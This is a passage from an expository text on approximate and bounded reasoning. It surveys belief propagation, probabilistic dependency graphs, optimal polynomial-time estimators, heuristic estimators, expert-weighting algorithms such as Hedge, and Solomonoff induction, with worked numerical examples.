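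Loopy belief propagation applies the same rule to graphs with loops, where it may count the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose X has probability 0.6, and Y and Z each have probability 0.5. For each pair, we have observed a signal that has probability 0.9 if the two agree and 0.1 if they differ. The signals favour agreement but not any particular value, so the exact posterior of X is still 0.6. But the messages carry the initial 0.6 around the loop in both directions and back to X as if it were new evidence. The algorithm's estimate for X rises to about 0.69 after one circuit and converges to about 0.77.

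On graphs with loops, the messages generally aren't guaranteed to settle, or to give accurate results if they do. If they keep oscillating, the user can see that something is wrong. In the example, they settle smoothly, so only an exact calculation or a different method would reveal the error. Even so, the method works well enough that decoders for error-correcting codes rely on it.

Variational methods approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution, adjusted to fit as closely as possible. A common choice treats all the unobserved variables as independent. The usual measure of fit is relative entropy, the average of log(q/p) weighted by q, where q is the probability of a case under the simpler distribution and p is its probability under the posterior. The fit also gives a lower bound on the probability of the observations.

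The bound is a poor guide to the probabilities of individual variables. Suppose the true posterior gives probability 0.49 to "A and B are both true", 0.49 to "both are false" and 0.01 to each case where only one is true. The correct probability of A is 0.5. The best independent approximation gives A and B each a probability of about 0.976, or each about 0.024, because it can fit one of the two likely cases well but not both. The lower bound is still valid, at about half the true probability of the observations, but the reported probability of A is off by about 0.476, close to the largest possible error of 0.5. Restarting the search elsewhere may find the other solution, but is not guaranteed to.

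### Tables that conflict

All these methods start from a single coherent distribution, and a Bayesian network cannot include a table that contradicts the others. Richardson and Halpern (2020), in *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, remove this restriction. Their graphs attach tables to arrows instead of nodes, and several tables may describe the same variable. Adding or deleting a table leaves the others unchanged.

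In one example, a traveller thinks that guns are illegal in a district with probability 0.95 and that "floomps" are illegal with probability 0.1. She then learns that "floomp" is probably a local word for a gun, and so believes with probability 0.92 that the two have the same legal status. Her beliefs about floomps now imply that guns are illegal with probability 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.164, not 0.95. A Bayesian network would force her to drop or change something at once, whereas a probabilistic dependency graph lets her keep all three probability tables despite the conflict and perhaps look up the law.

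To measure the conflict, Richardson and Halpern score each possible joint distribution by its relative entropy from each table, weighted by the modeller's confidence in that table. The inconsistency is the lowest total score. With equal weights and natural logarithms, the traveller's beliefs have an inconsistency of about 1.02, and the lowest-scoring distribution gives a probability of 0.66 that guns are illegal and 0.37 that floomps are. In a milder conflict from the paper, a study finds cancer in 10% of people who use tanning beds, but a mother puts the figure at 15%. For those people, the lowest-scoring distribution puts the probability of cancer at about 12%, and the inconsistency is about 0.006.

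The full score has a second term for how well a distribution fits the arrows. When the tables come from a Bayesian network, the network's own distribution has the best score, so the method gives the same probabilities as the network.

This score measures how far apart incoherent beliefs are, which the probability axioms don't do, but it doesn't measure how accurate they are. For example, replacing every table with equal probabilities would remove any inconsistency along with all the information in the tables.

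Computing the score can also be as hard as inference. A set of tables can encode the requirement that a formula be true, so detecting a conflict may require solving a satisfiability problem. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) proves that even approximating the inconsistency closely enough is as hard as counting satisfying assignments.

A reasoner with limited time can look for conflict in one part of the graph at a time. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues, including Richardson, 2026) develops this idea. At each step, the procedure selects some tables to examine (called attention) and some that it may change (called control). It computes the inconsistency of the first set and adjusts the second in the direction that reduces that inconsistency fastest. With control only over the traveller's table for guns, it would lower 0.95 to 0.164. With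 control only over the table that links the two words, it would have to raise the probability that guns are illegal while floomps are legal from 0.08 to at least 0.94. Both changes remove the conflict, and we cannot tell from the score which is right.

Samiei and colleagues show that belief propagation and several variational methods are instances of this procedure with particular choices of attention and control. They also tested it on random graphs of four to seven variables. The inconsistency fell whether the procedure examined all the tables, a random half of them, or those around one randomly chosen variable. These graphs are small enough to solve exactly, so the tests are weak evidence of how the procedure performs on large ones.

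A narrow view always underestimates the total conflict, and a repair in one place can create a new conflict elsewhere. The conditions under which the procedure converges are still unknown. Samiei and colleagues also give a reason to limit control even when computation is unlimited. If a graph includes preferences and actions as well as beliefs, one can remove a conflict by believing that the world already matches one's preferences.

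### Stopping the chain of inference early

People often work out the first consequences of an observation and stop there. In *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking*, Ellis and Spiegler (2026) model this with a Bayesian network whose probability tables are correct but whose user follows only some of the paths. She considers the unobserved variables in a fixed order. For each one, she uses only the paths open to her and conditions only on earlier variables that have such a path to it. In their main example, she can take two steps from a variable she has observed or chosen but none from one she has inferred.

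Their simplest logical case comes from Kakuro, a puzzle in which the numbers in each row and column must add up to a given sum. Suppose a row of two cells adds up to 10, a column of two cells adds up to 7, and they share a corner cell. If a hint reveals that the corner is 4, the solver can subtract it from each sum to find that the other row cell is 6 and the other column cell is 3. If the hint instead reveals the 6, she can infer that the corner is 4, but she must then use that inferred number to find the 3. The limited solver doesn't take this second step, so she uses only the column sum for the last cell. If the cells can hold any digit from 1 to 9 with equal probability, she gives each digit from 1 to 6 a probability of 1/6.

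The clues already settle the digit, so her uncertainty is logical, and the model predicts exactly what probabilities she will assign. Those probabilities are inconsistent, because she is certain that the corner is 4 and that the column adds up to 7, yet gives the last cell only a 1/6 probability of being 3. Ellis and Spiegler prove that a reasoner who infers nothing from unobserved variables treats them as independent of one another, given what she has observed.

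The same limit produces mistakes about ordinary facts. Suppose an object in an auction is worth the sum of two bidders' private signals. One bidder's signal is 5. Her rival's is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and he outbids her whenever it is 10. She therefore wins only when his signal is 0 and the object is worth 5. But unless she infers his bid from the fact that she won, and his signal from his bid, she expects the object to be worth 10. In an ascending auction she sees his bid, so the two steps available to her are enough. Experiments find that people bid more rationally in ascending auctions than in sealed ones.

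This agreement supports the model only moderately, because the modeller chooses which paths are open and can adapt them to each experiment. But Ellis and Spiegler derive one prediction that holds whichever paths are open. If the variables form a chain and the reasoner works along it from an observation at one end, the reasoner can have correct beliefs about a distant variable only if they have correct beliefs about every variable before it. Ellis and Spiegler propose using Kakuro puzzles in new experiments.

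The reasoner's limited beliefs agree with exact inference if the order follows the arrows and she carries information along every arrow into an unobserved variable. She doesn't need to consider longer paths separately. If she ignores a direct link between two unobserved variables in both directions, her beliefs are wrong for almost every distribution that fits the graph.

Ellis and Spiegler implement their model with a modified form of variable elimination. Following fewer paths makes the tables smaller, which can save an exponential amount of work, but the procedure may have to recompute variables it has already handled, so it does not always save work. Following more paths does not always improve the result either. In one of their examples, following an additional path while still ignoring others can lead to worse decisions, so a reasoner with time for one more step of inference cannot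 assume that it will bring her closer to the exact answer.

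## Estimating one quantity within a fixed time

Suppose someone has a minute to say how likely it is that 67,867,967 is prime. Trying every prime up to the number's square root, about 8,238, would settle the question, but there are 1,034 of them, too many to try by hand in a minute. A minute is enough, though, to recall how common primes are among numbers of this size and to rule out a few small factors.

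Near a large number x, about one whole number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Here ln x is about 18, so the starting estimate is 1/18, or 5.5%. The number ends in 7, so neither 2 nor 5 divides it. Its digits add up to 56, so 3 does not divide it either. Half of all whole numbers are odd, and they include every prime except 2, so ruling out the factor 2 doubles the estimate to 11%. Ruling out 3 and 5 multiplies it by 3/2 and 5/4, which brings it to about 21%.

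The starting figure treats the number as a random one of its size, so it assumes that whether the number is prime had nothing to do with why anyone asked about it. That assumption is doubtful here, because the number is the four-millionth prime and people mostly come across it in lists of primes. The multiplications assume that divisibility by 2, by 3 and by 5 are independent, which is exactly right, because 8 of any 30 consecutive numbers are divisible by none of the three, and 8/30 = 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5.

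Each further division changes the estimate. The number isn't divisible by 7, so the estimate rises by a factor of 7/6 to 24%. If it were divisible, the estimate would drop to 0. None of the 25 primes below 100 divides the number, and ruling them all out brings the estimate to 46%. After all 1,034 divisions, the number is certainly prime, but the same rule gives only about 89%. This is because the rule treats divisibility by different primes as independent, which is wrong for the larger primes. For example, no number of this size has three prime factors above 408, but the rule treats that as possible.

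### The best estimate a fast program can make

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, applies a similar calculation to a bet. A friend sees the licence plate 7614829, claims that the number is composite and offers odds of 10 to 1. The estimated probability that the number is prime is about 22%, so a $1 bet on prime should gain $1.42 on average. The number is 271 × 28,099, so the bettor loses the dollar. Kosoy judges estimators by their average error over many questions, because one lost bet does not show that 22% was a bad estimate.

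For each size k, there is a probability distribution over questions x, and each question has a correct answer f(x), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An estimator P must run in time polynomial in k. Its error is the average of (P(x) − f(x))². P is optimal if every polynomial-time rival Q satisfies

E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions of size k, and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other fixed power. Rivals may do better, but only by a negligible amount.

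Suppose the task is to estimate the probability that a number is prime, for numbers near 68 million that have no factor of 2, 3 or 5. An estimator that always answers 0.208 has an error of 0.165. A second estimator that also checks for a factor of 7, answering 0 if it finds one and 0.243 otherwise, has an error of 0.158. If such a gap persists as the numbers grow, the first estimator is not optimal. Kosoy notes that primes do not strictly suit the theory, because a polynomial-time program can decide whether a number is prime. The estimators would need tighter limits for any uncertainty to remain.

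The definition copies a property of conditional expectation. Someone who knows only some facts about x minimises the squared error by answering with the average of f over all the cases that fit those facts. Kosoy replaces "answers that depend only on the known facts" with "answers that a fast program can compute". In both settings, the errors of the best answer are uncorrelated with anything else the reasoner could have used:

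E[(P − f) × S] ≈ 0

for every polynomial-time program S with bounded output. Suppose this average were some number c well away from 0, for an S with outputs between −1 and 1. Then P − cS would also be a fast estimator, with an error lower by at least c², so P would not be optimal. In the example, let S be 1 when 7 divides the number and 0 otherwise. Then c is 0.208/7, or about 0.03.

Other familiar rules of probability also hold for optimal estimators, under technical conditions. Optimal estimators are well calibrated on any range of answers that they give often enough. If two claims cannot both be true, adding their estimates gives an optimal estimate of the probability that one of them is true. Dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B gives an optimal estimate of the probability of A given B, provided B is not too rare. Two optimal estimators for the same problem also differ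 very little on average.

An optimal estimator may still be uninformative. Suppose h is a one-way function (easy to compute but hard to reverse) that never gives two inputs the same output. Someone picks two random strings of k bits, x and y, and publishes h(x) and y. The question is whether x and y both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. The published strings determine the answer, so the uncertainty is purely logical. But anyone with a fast program that did noticeably better than chance could use it to reverse h. Kosoy proves that always assigning probability one half is optimal here if such functions exist, which nobody has proved.

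Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist in two broad cases. Both proofs relax the condition on ε by allowing a rival estimator to have a large advantage at some time budgets, as long as a weighted average of its advantage tends to zero as longer budgets are included.

One proof applies to every problem, but it assumes the estimator can use advice, a short string that depends on the size and the time budget but not on the question. The advice is the best program of limited length, and there may be no way to compute it.

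The other proof needs no advice if a fast program can generate random questions along with their answers, or with estimates of the answers that are right on average. For instance, the program could multiply two random primes, and the question could be whether the tens digit of the smaller prime is odd. The estimator generates a batch of solved examples and tries every program up to a certain length on them. It then uses the program with the smallest squared error on the examples to estimate the answer to the real question. With programs of up to 20 bits, Kosoy's construction needs 160,000 examples, which means over 300 billion runs. The construction proves that an optimal estimator exists, but it is impractical to run.

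For some problems there is no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose the only question of size k is whether the digit of π at position 2ᵏ is odd. For each k, either the program that always answers "odd" or the one that always answers "even" has an error of 0. An optimal estimator must do about as well as both, so it must be nearly certain of the right answer every time. If no fast program can manage that, no estimator is optimal. Answering one half seems sensible, but its error is always 0.25. (A logical inductor can instead learn how often such digits are odd.)

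### Independent until shown otherwise

Some questions, such as whether the twin prime conjecture is true, belong to no obvious distribution. Mathematicians still have good reasons to expect the conjecture to be true, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to make such reasons precise in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. The presumption of independence means estimating the probability of "A and B" as P(A) × P(B) until an argument shows that A and B are connected, and then revising the estimate.

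If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/ln² x. Summing this over x up to a million gives about 6,250 pairs of twin primes. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The probability that 3 divides neither number is 1/3, not the 2/3 × 2/3 that independence would give, which lowers the estimate by a quarter. Correcting for every prime factor raises the original estimate by about 32%, to about 8,250. The actual count is 8,169.

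The equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ shows how a series of arguments can move an estimate. Does it have a solution in positive whole numbers? Let a be at least as large as b, and start with a = 6. Of the 1,296 numbers from 1,297 to 2,592, six have the form 6⁴ + b⁴, and one, 7⁴, is a fourth power. If these properties are independent, the chance of a match is about 6/1,296, or 0.5%. Treating different values of a as independent as well gives a 2.8% chance of a solution for some a. Christiano and his co-authors then revise the figure:

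- 7⁴ − 6⁴ is 1,105, which is not a fourth power. That rules out a = 6 and lowers the estimate to 2.3%.
- If a and b had a common factor, dividing it out would give a smaller solution. Only pairs without one need checking, and the estimate falls to 1.4%.
- Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of each range, so they should coincide more often. The estimate rises to 1.7%.
- Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises the estimate to 2.2%.

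The chance of a solution shrinks quickly as *a* grows, so checking a modest number of cases can bring the estimate down to about 0.01%. Fermat proved that there is no solution.

The method fails badly for cubes. It assigns probability 1 to a³ + b³ = c³ having a solution and predicts about three solutions with a and b below a million, but no solutions exist. An algebraic identity known for centuries turns any solution into a larger one, and further analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability drops from 1 to 0. The method had estimated the probability as if solutions occurred by chance, without accounting for a connection between them that nobody had noticed yet.

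The method does better on a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation has no solutions, but the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, though very rare. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

### What a heuristic estimator must do

Christiano and colleagues want a program that revises estimates in this way. Their proposed heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression and a set of formal arguments, and returns an estimate. It resembles a proof checker in that someone else must supply the arguments. They ask for six properties:

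- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Given a proof that X is at least 0, the estimate of X is never negative, whatever other arguments come with the proof.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

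In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties. One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. If nobody can prove anything about two yes-or-no quantities, this estimator gives each of their four combinations a probability of 1/2, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1.

Another candidate method works through a logical circuit and treats all the intermediate values as independent. This assumption causes errors, as it did with the brackets of a formula. In one circuit with three random input bits, two of the intermediate values share an input, so the method estimates the probability of an output of 1 as 0.47 instead of 0.25. A more elaborate version tracks selected correlations, but it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

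Random sampling would give a good answer for this small circuit, but distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples. An argument about a circuit's structure can sometimes distinguish two such probabilities quickly. Christiano and his co-authors also think such an argument can show why a probability has the value it does, which sampling cannot. They are mainly interested in applying heuristic arguments to neural networks.

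A valid argument would sometimes make even an ideal estimator less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the estimator has no reason to expect one value over the other, so it estimates their sum as 0. A proof that A is 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. Someone could therefore mislead the estimator by choosing which true facts to prove.

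### Errors that nobody can predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 lowers it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

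Before the first proof, the next estimate will be 85.5 plus an unknown digit, which averages 90. So the estimate of the next estimate should equal the current one. The general rule, called iterated estimation, is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and Π′ is a smaller set contained in Π. In probability theory, the law of iterated expectations says the same of conditional expectations.

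But a program can satisfy the rule by returning its current estimate whenever the expression to be estimated is one of its own later estimates. It would then satisfy the rule even if its other estimates were poor. Checking a less contrived estimator is also difficult, because one must work out how a complicated program estimates its own output.

The 2024 paper therefore also considers average errors over a distribution, as Kosoy does. It counts an estimator as accurate for a chosen predictor X if the average of (Y − the estimate) × X is 0. Kosoy asks for something similar for every fast program S but allows a small correlation, while the 2024 paper requires the average to be exactly 0 but only for a short list of predictors. Even such an estimator can be too hard to compute. One test problem is to estimate the expected product of several correlated quantities that follow a joint normal distribution.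 Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that computing an accurate linear estimator for this problem is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula, and they conjecture that no accurate estimator of any kind is feasible. An approximately accurate one is feasible under certain assumptions about the predictors, but they leave the general case open.

### Average accuracy or stated reasons

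Kosoy's guarantee depends on which questions one expects. An estimate of 21% for 67,867,967 makes sense if the questions are random numbers that pass the same three tests, but it is far too low if they come from a list of primes. The guarantee also doesn't limit the error on any single number. Kosoy doubts that claims such as "there are no odd perfect numbers" have meaningful probabilities (a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors). A bet on whether a given number is prime can be settled within a known time by testing the number, but a bet on odd perfect numbers may never be settled.

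Heuristic estimators are meant for claims like this too. They would give an estimate and the arguments behind it, so a critic could point out a missing connection and see how the estimate changes. But their error has no guaranteed limit, and Christiano and his co-authors do not require them to be calibrated.

The case for trusting them therefore rests on how well informal heuristic arguments have worked. In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They caution against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard they may be too easily convinced. The figure also doesn't measure how often such arguments reach the right answer, since nobody yet knows which of these conjectures are true.

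## Weighting experts by their record

Someone who has several ways of estimating an answer, called experts, and no argument for preferring one can use them all and give more weight to those that have done well. The guarantees for this approach hold regardless of why an expert succeeds, and they apply to the digits of π as well as to coin tosses. They do require that the correct answers become known, because each expert's weight is based on how well its past estimates matched those answers.

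### The mixture algorithm

A mixture is a weighted average of the experts' predictions in which Bayes' rule updates the weights. The weights start out positive and add up to 1. Each round has three steps:

1. Every expert gives a probability that some event will occur, and the mixture predicts the weighted average.
2. The outcome arrives.
3. Multiply each expert's weight by the probability that the expert gave to the actual outcome, and divide by the probability that the mixture gave it. The weights again add up to 1.

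Suppose experts A and B start with weights of 1/2 each, and A gives an event a probability of 0.9 while B gives it 0.4. The mixture's prediction is their weighted average, 0.65. If the event occurs, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.65 ≈ 0.69 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.65 ≈ 0.31. If it does not occur, the weights become about 0.14 for A and 0.86 for B.

Suppose the event occurs, and in the next round A and B give another event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. The mixture now gives A more weight and predicts 0.646. If this event occurs too, the mixture has given the pair of outcomes a probability of 0.65 × 0.646 = 0.42. A gave the pair 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and B gave it 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and the average of these is also 0.42.

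This is no coincidence. Before any round, an expert's weight is its initial weight times the product of the probabilities it has given to the outcomes so far, divided by the same product for the mixture. Multiplying the mixture's next prediction by its product so far therefore cancels the division. After any number of rounds,

mixture's product = w₁ × (expert 1's product) + … + w_N × (expert N's product),

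where w₁, …, w_N are the initial weights. No term in the sum is negative, so the mixture's product is at least w times the product of any expert with initial weight w. Total logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the product, so

mixture's loss ≤ expert's loss + ln(1/w).

The regret to that expert is thus at most ln(1/w), or ln N if N experts start with equal weights. In the example, the mixture's regret to A is 0.87 − 0.33 = 0.54, which is below the bound of ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

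The proof holds for every sequence of outcomes, and the bound does not grow with the number of rounds. On the powers of 3, an equal mixture of the cautious forecaster and the expert that uses the cycle has a loss below 11 after 1,000 days, compared with 10 for that expert alone. The bound grows slowly with the number of experts, N, since ln N is 6.9 for a thousand experts and 13.8 for a million.

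No forecaster can guarantee a regret of less than ln N in general. Suppose each of eight experts predicts a different three-bit sequence with certainty. There are only eight such sequences, so one expert will have a loss of 0. But any forecaster's probabilities for the eight sequences add up to 1, so at least one sequence gets a probability of 1/8 or less. If that sequence occurs, the forecaster's regret is at least ln 8.

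Freund, Schapire and colleagues write in *Using and combining predictors that specialize* that people have rediscovered this algorithm many times, in data compression, statistics and investment management. A Bayesian would interpret each weight as the probability that the expert describes the world correctly. The proof does not require that interpretation or assume that any expert is correct, though a mixture of poor experts may itself be poor.

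### Hedge and other losses

Many forecasters care about mistakes, money or squared error instead of logarithmic loss. *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) adapted a weighting rule by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth to a much wider class of problems. The resulting algorithm is now known as Hedge, or exponential weights.

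Suppose every expert has a loss between 0 and 1 in each round. Hedge picks an expert at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and follows its advice. When the losses arrive, it multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The number η, called the learning rate, controls how strongly the weights react. (With logarithmic loss and η = 1, the factor e^(−loss) is just the probability that the expert gave to the outcome, so this is the update that a mixture makes.)

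After T rounds, Hedge's expected regret to the best of N experts is at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large because Hedge shifts weight away from bad experts slowly, while a large η makes the second term large because lucky or unlucky results change the weights too much. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) minimizes the bound, which is then √((T ln N)/2).

For 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.136, and an expert with 17 more mistakes than another has a tenth of the other's weight. The bound is about 34 units of loss in total, or 0.034 a round. Over 100,000 rounds, it rises to 339 in total but falls to 0.0034 a round.

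To prove the bound, leave out the rescaling and follow the total weight W, which starts at 1. Each round multiplies W by the weighted average of e^(−η × loss). By a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma, this average is at most e^(−ηa + η²/8), where a is the average loss, which is also Hedge's expected loss in that round. So if Hedge's total expected loss is H,

ln W ≤ −ηH + η²T/8.

On the other hand, W is at least the best expert's own weight, which is e^(−ηL)/N if that expert's total loss is L. Therefore

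ln W ≥ −ηL − ln N.

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by η gives the bound on H − L. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) use a cruder inequality that gives a bound twice as large. They also report that a tighter analysis matches the known lower bound.

Coin tosses show why no forecaster can avoid regret that grows with √T. Suppose one expert always predicts heads and another always predicts tails. Over 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, every forecaster makes 500 mistakes on average. The better of the two experts makes only about 487 on average, because the coin rarely lands heads exactly half the time. So any forecaster's average regret is about 13, compared with Hedge's bound of 19 for two experts.

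The best η depends on T. A forecaster who doesn't know T in advance can restart Hedge after 1 round, then after 2 more, 4 more and so on, choosing η to suit the length of each block. This multiplies the bound by at most about 3.4.

Hedge can do much better when the experts are easy to tell apart. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) restates a bound that depends on the best expert's loss L instead of on T. The expected regret is at most a constant times √(L ln N) + ln N, so if some expert never errs, it stays below a multiple of ln N however long the game lasts. This holds even if the experts adapt to what has happened so far. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) considers losses that are independent from round to round, where one expert's average loss per round is lower than every other's by at least Δ. A version of Hedge then has an expected regret to that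 expert of at most (4 ln N + 25)/Δ. For ten experts and a gap of 0.1, this limit is about 342, so it becomes useful only after tens of thousands of rounds.

Regret also depends on the form of the loss. With squared error and η = 1/2, predicting the weighted average of the experts' probabilities keeps regret below 2 ln N on every sequence. For ten experts, this bound is about 4.6, however many rounds there are. The bound is this low because, under squared error, predicting an average is better than picking an expert at random. If two equally weighted experts predict 0 and 1, predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25, whereas picking one of them at random gives an average loss of 0.5.

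### Running the experts

Regret grows with the logarithm of the number of experts, but the computation grows in proportion to the number, because the forecaster must run every expert in every round. There are about two million programs of up to 20 bits, and under logarithmic loss the regret to the best of them is at most 14.6. For programs of up to 100 bits, the limit is only 70, but there are over 10³⁰ of them, far too many to run.

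One way to reduce the work is to let experts abstain. Avrim Blum introduced such experts in 1997, and in the same year Freund, Schapire and their co-authors showed how to convert a large family of weighting algorithms to handle them, calling them specialists. To sort news articles by topic, for example, an algorithm can treat each word as a specialist that makes a prediction only for articles that contain it. The vocabulary may have 100,000 words, but each article contains few of them, so the algorithm uses few specialists at a time.

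The modified mixture averages only the active specialists' predictions, in proportion to their weights. Once the outcome is known, it updates those weights as before but keeps their total the same, and it leaves the other weights unchanged. Suppose A, B and C each have a weight of 1/3, and C abstains. If A and B predict 0.9 and 0.4 and the event occurs, their weights become 0.46 and 0.21, which still add up to 2/3, and C keeps its 1/3.

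The result is the same as if C had predicted 0.65, like the mixture. *MetaCURL* (2024) uses this equivalence to turn guarantees for ordinary experts into guarantees for specialists. In rounds where C abstains, it is assigned the mixture's loss, so those rounds add nothing to the regret. The ordinary bound of ln(1/w) therefore applies to the regret over the rounds in which C makes a prediction.

The guarantee per active round is weaker for a specialist that rarely makes a prediction. With 1,000 equally weighted specialists, the regret to each is at most 6.9, which is 0.007 a round for one that is active 1,000 times but 0.14 a round for one that is active 50 times. With Hedge, the guarantee also depends on the learning rate η. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) proves the bound (ln N)/η + ηT/8 for specialists, where T now counts only the rounds in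 which the specialist is active. If η is 0.136, the best choice for ten experts over 1,000 rounds, the bound for a specialist with 50 active rounds is about 18. The best η for that specialist would give 7.6, but the best η depends on the number of active rounds, which can differ between specialists.

A few specialists can replace many ordinary experts. Suppose the questions are numbered, and each last digit has two candidate rules, one that always predicts 0.9 and one that always predicts 0.1. Choosing a rule for each digit gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, each of which could be run as an expert. Twenty specialists, one for each digit and rule, give exactly the same predictions, and only two are active in any round. The mixture's regret to the better rule for each digit is at most ln 2, so its total regret to the best combination is at most 10 ln 2, which equals ln 1,024. Freund and his co-authors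 use this kind of decomposition to compete with the best pruned version of a decision graph, and with sequences of experts in which the best one changes over time.

*Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) applies the idea to weather forecasts. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) describes how Tosh and Hsu used specialists in 2022 to find a single predictor that performs well on each of many groups of cases. The regret to an expert again counts only the rounds when that expert is active.

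Abstention also lets the set of experts grow. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) applies it to experts that join late, treating each one as having agreed with the mixture until it arrived. With suitable weights, the list of experts can be infinite. For example, expert k can have the weight 1/(k(k + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These weights add up to 1, as they must, which equal weights on an infinite list could not do. If expert k joins on day k, the forecaster runs only n experts on day n. Expert 1,000 has a weight of about one in a million, so the regret to it from day 1,000 onwards is at most 13.8.

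### Solomonoff's mixture over all programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture that covers every pattern a computer could generate. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain it by imagining a computer that can run any program and receives its program from coin tosses, one bit per toss. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. Tossing a coin produces a particular program p of L bits with probability 2^(−L), so

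M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum counts each program only up to the last bit it needs to print x. After the data x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Suppose the data are 1111 and, for simplicity, that only two programs fit. A program of 5 bits prints 1s forever, and one of 9 bits prints four 1s and then 0s. The first has 16 times the weight of the second, so the probability of another 1 is 16/17, or about 0.94. Solomonoff's mixture gives more weight to simple explanations without excluding any computable one.

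The error bound follows from the same argument as for a finite mixture. If the shortest program that generates the sequence has K bits, its weight is 2^(−K), and the total logarithmic loss is at most ln(2^K) = K ln 2. M's probability for the wrong bit is never larger than its logarithmic loss at that step, so the sum of these probabilities over the entire infinite sequence is also at most K ln 2. For a sequence that a 1,000-bit program generates, this bound is about 693. Because the sum is finite, M's probability for the right bit must converge to 1.

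A similar bound holds if a random process generates the data and some program computes the process's probabilities. The squared differences between M's predictions and the true probabilities, summed over all rounds, have an expected total of at most K ln 2 plus a constant, where K is now the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities. K depends on the programming language, but changing the language increases K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

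The bound limits the total error, so M can still make odd predictions at particular steps. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that M gives a higher probability to a 0 after exactly 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093 ones, though both probabilities are almost negligible. This is because a program that stops printing 1s after a round number is shorter.

A short program can print the digits of π, so M soon predicts them with near certainty, including digits that nobody has calculated, rather than giving each possible digit a probability of one tenth. But this assumes unlimited computation, which removes the logical uncertainty that the other methods are meant to handle.

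No program can compute M. If one could, another program could compute M's prediction for each bit of its own output and print a bit to which M gave a probability of at most 0.6. At least one of the two bits always qualifies, and an approximate value of M is enough to find it. The resulting sequence would be computable, so by the error bound M's probability for the correct next bit would have to approach 1, but the program keeps it from ever exceeding 0.6. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives a proof along these lines.

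One can still approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer and adding each program's weight once its output begins with x. The estimate never falls, but there is no way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing yet will eventually print x. Predictions can rise or fall, because they divide one such estimate by another. Suppose the programs found so far give M(x) ≥ 0.010 and M(x1) ≥ 0.006, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 0.6. If the search then finds a program of weight 0.005 that continues x with a 0, the estimate drops to 0.4. Later programs may raise it again. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that the estimates converge to the right value in the limit, but that another step may move them further from it.

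The argument against computing M also shows that, for every forecaster a computer can run, there is a computable sequence on which the forecaster never gives the correct bit a probability above 0.6. The program that generates this sequence has to run the forecaster, so it takes longer than the forecaster. The forecaster takes longer than any expert it runs, so this program cannot be one of its experts.

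### Late answers

The bounds for mixtures and Hedge assume that each answer arrives before the next prediction. When the questions are calculations, the answer may come much later, and the forecaster may repeat a mistake many times before then. Suppose two equally weighted experts give a claim probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the forecaster has to predict it 100 times before learning whether it is true. The mixture assigns a probability of one half every time, for a total loss of 69.3. If the claim is true, the better expert has a loss of 10.5, so the regret is 58.8. With immediate answers, the regret would have been less than 0.7.

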